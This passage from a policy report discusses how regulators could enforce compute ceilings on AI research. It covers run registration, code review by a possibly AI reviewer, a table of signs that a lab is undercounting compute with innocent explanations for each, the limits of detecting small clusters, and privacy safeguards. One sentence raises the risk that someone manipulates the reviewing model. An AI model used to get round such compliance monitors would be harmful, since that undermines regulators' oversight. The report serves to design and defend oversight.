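| Classifying chip activity | Finds undeclared work | Needs substantial research |

Under advance registration, the laboratory would file its question, planned runs and an estimate of their total compute. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations, but it would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse. Researchers often change their plans after seeing early results, so the laboratory should be able to add runs as long as it keeps a record of the original plan and the date of each change.

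A code reviewer could then compare the plan with the software, and might find that a script reads results from two supposedly unrelated projects. Scher suggests an AI reviewer that also examines experiment logs and research documents, and reports only what matters for compliance. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the review covers all the code and that nobody has manipulated the reviewing model.

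### Signs of a bad count

Patterns across many records can tell an inspector where to look first, though each of them can have an innocent cause:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Many runs just under the ceiling | The laboratory planned its experiments to comply | Look for shared weights or comparisons |
| Checkpoints without parents | The creator of a public model lost the training log, or a file conversion changed the hash | Compare the weights with known models |
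| Projects that end when a budget resets | Grants and quarterly plans end on the same dates | See whether the next project continues the work |
| Unusually many repeats | The results vary a lot between seeds | Rerun a segment from each repeat |
| Very low utilisation | The software is new, or the chips are waiting for data | Test the same code on another cluster |
| More idle time after a refused application | The team had reserved chips for the refused work | Examine power readings for those hours |

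A laboratory's past runs are a useful comparison. Suppose its declared operations usually equal 40 percent of what its chips could have performed, but only 30 percent for runs just below the ceiling. Those runs may really be less efficient because they are larger. But if the figure returns to 40 percent for approved runs slightly above the ceiling, the laboratory has probably been underestimating the operations in the runs below it.

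### Research too small to find

All of these checks start from chips the regulator knows about. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP, would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied, and Scher calls hardware on this scale "effectively undetectable". At 40 percent utilisation, eight H100s would perform 10^21 FLOP in under four days and reach a ceiling of 10^22 in about five weeks. The MIRI draft allows 16 such chips outside monitored facilities.

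To find a hidden cluster, the regulator would have to rely mostly on people. Baker and colleagues suggest asking staff to check declarations, because an employee who does not know that a violation has occurred may still notice that a declaration is wrong. A run record would give staff something specific to check, such as a list of projects or the number of chips in a room.

Regulators may also be able to detect hidden research after it succeeds, because a laboratory that develops a new method on a few secret chips may want to use it on a large, monitored cluster. Scher proposes reviewing training code there for unfamiliar methods. This could stop the laboratory from using the method at scale, though it would not undo the discovery.

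### Privacy and trade secrets

The records would contain much of what a laboratory wants to keep private. Its training data may include personal or medical information, and its code may contain trade secrets. Even a list of failed runs would help a competitor avoid repeating them. A leak would spread the knowledge that the ceiling is supposed to limit.

The MIRI draft requires a log of officials' access to data and bars inspectors from taking storage devices away. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes confidential computing, in which both sides agree on a program that examines private files and reveals only the result. Recent chips support some uses of confidential computing, but the Board warns that it may not withstand every state's intelligence services.

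A drafter could also divide the record into an open part and a closed part. The regulator would always see the identifiers, owners, dates, operations and checkpoint hashes, which are enough to add up most runs. The laboratory would keep the code, data and detailed plans, file their hashes with the regulator, and open the material itself only for a sample or an investigation. This would make it harder for the regulator to spot a sweep that the laboratory had split between projects, because evidence that the runs were being compared would usually be in the closed part.

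Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Baker and colleagues would limit this danger by monitoring only work that uses thousands of chips for months. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would require monitoring much smaller projects, because so few chips are needed to reach it. University groups would have to keep the same records as large companies, with far fewer people to do it.
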